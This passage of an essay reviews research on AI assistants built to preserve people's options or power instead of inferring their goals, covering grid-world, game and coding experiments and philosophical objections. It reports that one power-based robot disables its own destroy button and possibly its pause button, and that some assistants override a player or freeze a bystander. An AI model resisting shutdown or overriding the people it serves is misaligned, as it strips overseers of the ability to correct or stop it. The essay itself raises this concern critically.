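The calculation doesn't depend on what Maria wants, and she can have 3 bits of empowerment without ever leaving the kitchen. But many researchers now use "effective empowerment", which is easier to estimate because it is based on how the person actually behaves instead of the maximum. If Maria always goes to the kitchen, her effective empowerment is zero even with every door open, because an observer learns nothing from seeing her do what she always does. An assistant that maximised this version would have some reason to disrupt settled habits.

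### Assistants that don't need to know the goal

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) reported what was, to their knowledge, the first successful use of the idea to assist real people. They first tested it in a simulation where heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person on a grid. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see which square the person was trying to reach. Some versions of the assistant guessed the goal from the person's movements, and another only increased the person's empowerment. The results below are from 100 trials in which the person started in the centre with a block on each side.

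| How the assistant worked | Trials in which the person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guessed between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Guessed among all squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increased empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The guessing assistants failed when they pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave them no further clues. The empowering assistant was slower but never got stuck this way. So Du and colleagues recommend inferring the goal when there are few candidate goals and the right one is among them, though this is often hard to ensure.

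Twenty people then played a game in which they tried to land a spacecraft between two flags while a software copilot shared the controls. They succeeded 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that also earned a bonus for keeping the craft in positions from which it could reach many others. The bonus was a rough substitute for empowerment, which would have taken too long to compute. Both copilots earned reward for landing in the right place, though they couldn't see where that was. The experiment therefore tested empowerment as an addition to a goal rather than a replacement for one.

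When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering, because a craft in the air can reach many more places than one on the ground. This is a general problem with preserving options, since people often give them up to get what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a couple who have a child. They will have fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to stop them from having the child.

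Myers and colleagues made effective empowerment practical in more complex settings, including Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game. The assistant's partner was a program trained to imitate human players. In three kitchens, the pairs scored 72, 8.4 and 91, compared with 59, 6.0 and 69 when the assistant moved at random, and 60, 6.0 and 39 when it inferred its partner's reward function. Because the reward-inferring assistant did no better than random movement in two kitchens and only slightly better in the other, its scores may reflect that particular method more than inferring rewards in general.

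They also proved that, over a long enough period, raising effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of average reward. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world. Under this assumption, a cook in Overcooked would be as likely to want an onion on the floor as a finished soup. Real people's goals are far from evenly spread, so the theorem gives little assurance that empowerment will help them get what they want.

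In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. They trained it to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer's next step became hard to predict. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than a model without this training that was limited to short suggestions. The programmers accepted 8.1% of the assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from the assistant.

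The trained assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, and people may just have liked being interrupted less. The method finds decisions by how unpredictable they are, not how important they are. Whether a programmer calls a variable "total" or "sum" may be hard to predict but matter far less than whether to store customers' passwords safely, which may be easy to predict.

### Ten lamps and a front door

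Empowerment counts trivial options along with important ones. Ten lamps with separate switches can make 1,024 patterns of light, so they give Maria 10 bits. A front door, which she can leave by or not, gives her one bit. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would lock the door if doing so let it install two more lamps. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves more generally that an empowering assistant can choose controls that affect many irrelevant things over controls that would let the person achieve every goal she might have.

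The obvious repair is to treat all the patterns of light as one outcome, which requires someone to decide that lamps don't matter and doors do, presumably by thinking about what people care about. A photographer might disagree. Dividing outcomes by their physical differences is no better, because there are far more of these than anyone could care about, down to the position of every speck of dust.

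The designer must also choose how far ahead the assistant looks. A packet of cigarettes gives Martin more options tonight, but over thirty years it may take away many more by making him ill. The assistant might therefore buy the packet if it considered only tonight, but not if it considered the next thirty years. By choosing the period, the designer largely decides whether the assistant helps Martin smoke, without anyone having asked him.

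### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to solve the lamp problem by measuring a person's power to achieve goals. They don't ask what her goals are. They list goals she might have, and estimate her chance of achieving each one if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. Ignoring that discount, and with the setting they recommend, the formula is

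power = log₂(*C*₁² + *C*₂² + …)

where *C*₁ is her chance of achieving the first goal, and so on. If she can be sure of reaching any of eight rooms, she has 3 bits of power, the same as her empowerment. Squaring the chances rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes at 50% each, is worth log₂(4 × ¼), which is zero.

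The formula works better in Martin's case than Sugden's criterion does. Suppose that with cigarettes in the house, he is certain to succeed if his goal is to smoke, but has only a 30% chance if his goal is to abstain for the evening. His power is log₂(1 + 0.09), or about 0.12 bits. If the nearest cigarettes are at a shop ten minutes away, his chances might be 90% and 80%, which gives log₂(0.81 + 0.64), or about 0.54 bits. The assistant should therefore keep cigarettes out of the house, and it can conclude this without deciding whether he really wants to smoke.

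A robot that used this measure would offer a limited menu, because people choose badly from long ones. In the simplest case, the best number of options is about *e*^β − 1, where β measures how reliably a person picks the option that serves her goal. If β is 2, the robot should offer about six options, and if β is 3, about 19. An assistant that maximised empowerment would instead offer as many as it could. The robot would also sometimes check an order before carrying it out, in case the person had made a mistake.

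In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version on a small grid where a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This shows the method can work, but the possible goals are easy to list on a grid.

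The measure also has worrying consequences. If the robot has one button that pauses it and another that destroys it, then for most settings of Heitzig and Potham's model it will disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working, because a destroyed robot can never help anyone again. It may disable the pause button too if its help seems valuable enough. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether this behaviour is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases human power by their measure. But people may urgently need to switch off a robot that overestimates its own usefulness, and such a robot is the most likely to stop them.

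### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant must also decide whose options to preserve. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with boxes in the way. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's effective empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 random layouts.

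| What the assistant could do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Serving the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the top two rows could easily be due to chance, but the others are too large for that. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-serving assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze her to remove it. The empowering assistant modelled her as moving at random from the start, so it had less reason to freeze her. The results are some evidence for empowerment as a target, although the empowering assistant still harmed the bystander in more than a quarter of layouts.

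The researchers then trained an assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved less. Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight, and they point out that the environment doesn't determine what the weights should be.

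Heitzig and Potham choose weights that protect whoever has least. At one setting of their measure, if two people can each choose between two certain outcomes, no gain to one can make up for taking away the other's choice. At a stricter setting, even gains to seven other people can't make up for it. This is a moral position about rights, though one that many people will find attractive. Heitzig and Potham call the six numbers in their measure "normative parameters". These numbers set, among other things, how much to discount the future and how much inequality to tolerate. The target therefore still depends on value judgments, but a designer who has to write them down as six numbers is easier to argue with than one who says that her system serves "human values".

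### Lists of capabilities

Another approach is to specify which options matter. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge how well people's lives are going by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could have eaten. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) explains that in Nussbaum's version, a person is free to leave a capability unused. Her list of central capabilities includes bodily health, practical reason, friendship and play. Sen preferred to leave the choice of capabilities to public discussion.

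Such a list gives an assistant a reason to keep the front door open but no reason to install more lamps. Its authority comes from a view of what people need to live well. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) quotes Nussbaum calling her approach "evaluative and ethical from the start", and stresses that she doesn't derive it from a theory of human nature. She holds that a life lacking even one of the central capabilities is not worthy of human dignity. A monk who chose a silent monastery might disagree about friendship, though Nussbaum could answer that he still has the capability and has chosen not to use it.

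The items also differ in how much they depend on folk psychology. Bodily health depends on it very little, but practical reason depends on it a great deal, because practical reason means being able to form an idea of what is good and plan one's life by it. Heitzig and Potham avoid lists partly because lists are hard to compile, and partly because an AI would need a deep understanding of what the items mean.

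A list of capacities to protect can include practical reason, which counting bits or comparing menus of options misses. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI could pursue a person's stated aim while gradually making her less able to revise it. Suppose Maria's assistant manages her career so smoothly that she stops asking whether she likes it. Every other job may still be open to her, but she has lost some of her capacity for practical reason.

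*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reintroduces values in its proposed way to measure disempowerment in conversations with chatbots. In one of its examples, someone discusses a public comment with a chatbot and, without noticing, comes under pressure to put economic needs above the environment, or the reverse. She could still submit a comment that reflected her own values, but she counts as disempowered under the framework because her sense of what matters has changed. Most people would probably agree that something has gone wrong, but to detect it, researchers need to know what she valued beforehand, and people partly construct their views while discussing them.

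### How the four views judge the target

A realist will say that options matter because people want things, and want some things much more than others. She will prefer a compromise Heitzig and Potham suggest, in which the robot starts by weighting all possible goals equally and adjusts the weights as it learns about the person. This would save Maria from the lamps, but it would also bring back the difficulty of inferring what people want from what they do.

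Preserving people's options suits the fragmentation view better. The assistant doesn't have to decide whether Martin's craving, his enjoyment or his wish to quit is his real desire, as long as it keeps both smoking and abstaining possible for him. But the formula gives the two goals equal weight, and some of his friends would say abstaining deserves more.

Heitzig and Potham's method will be familiar to someone who holds the stance view, because it relies on the intentional stance. To estimate Martin's chance of abstaining if that were his goal, the robot has to treat him as an agent with that goal and predict what he would do. It has to do the same for thousands of goals he has never had. Those predictions go well beyond anything he has done, and equally good interpretations of a person tend to differ in such cases.

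An eliminativist can accept the 2005 definition of empowerment, because it mentions only actions and later states, and an action can be any movement of the body. She can't use Heitzig and Potham's measure so easily, since it depends on what people would do if they had certain goals. She also needs a way to decide that doors matter more than lamps without asking what anyone cares about. She could count only the outcomes that affect people's bodies, such as whether they can get food, medicine and shelter, but she would then rely on a short list of interests.

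Sugden can say that options are worth preserving because a person might come to want any of them, and Heitzig and Potham say much the same about goals. An eliminativist can't give that reason because she denies that desires exist, but she can still preserve people's options as a precaution in case she is wrong.
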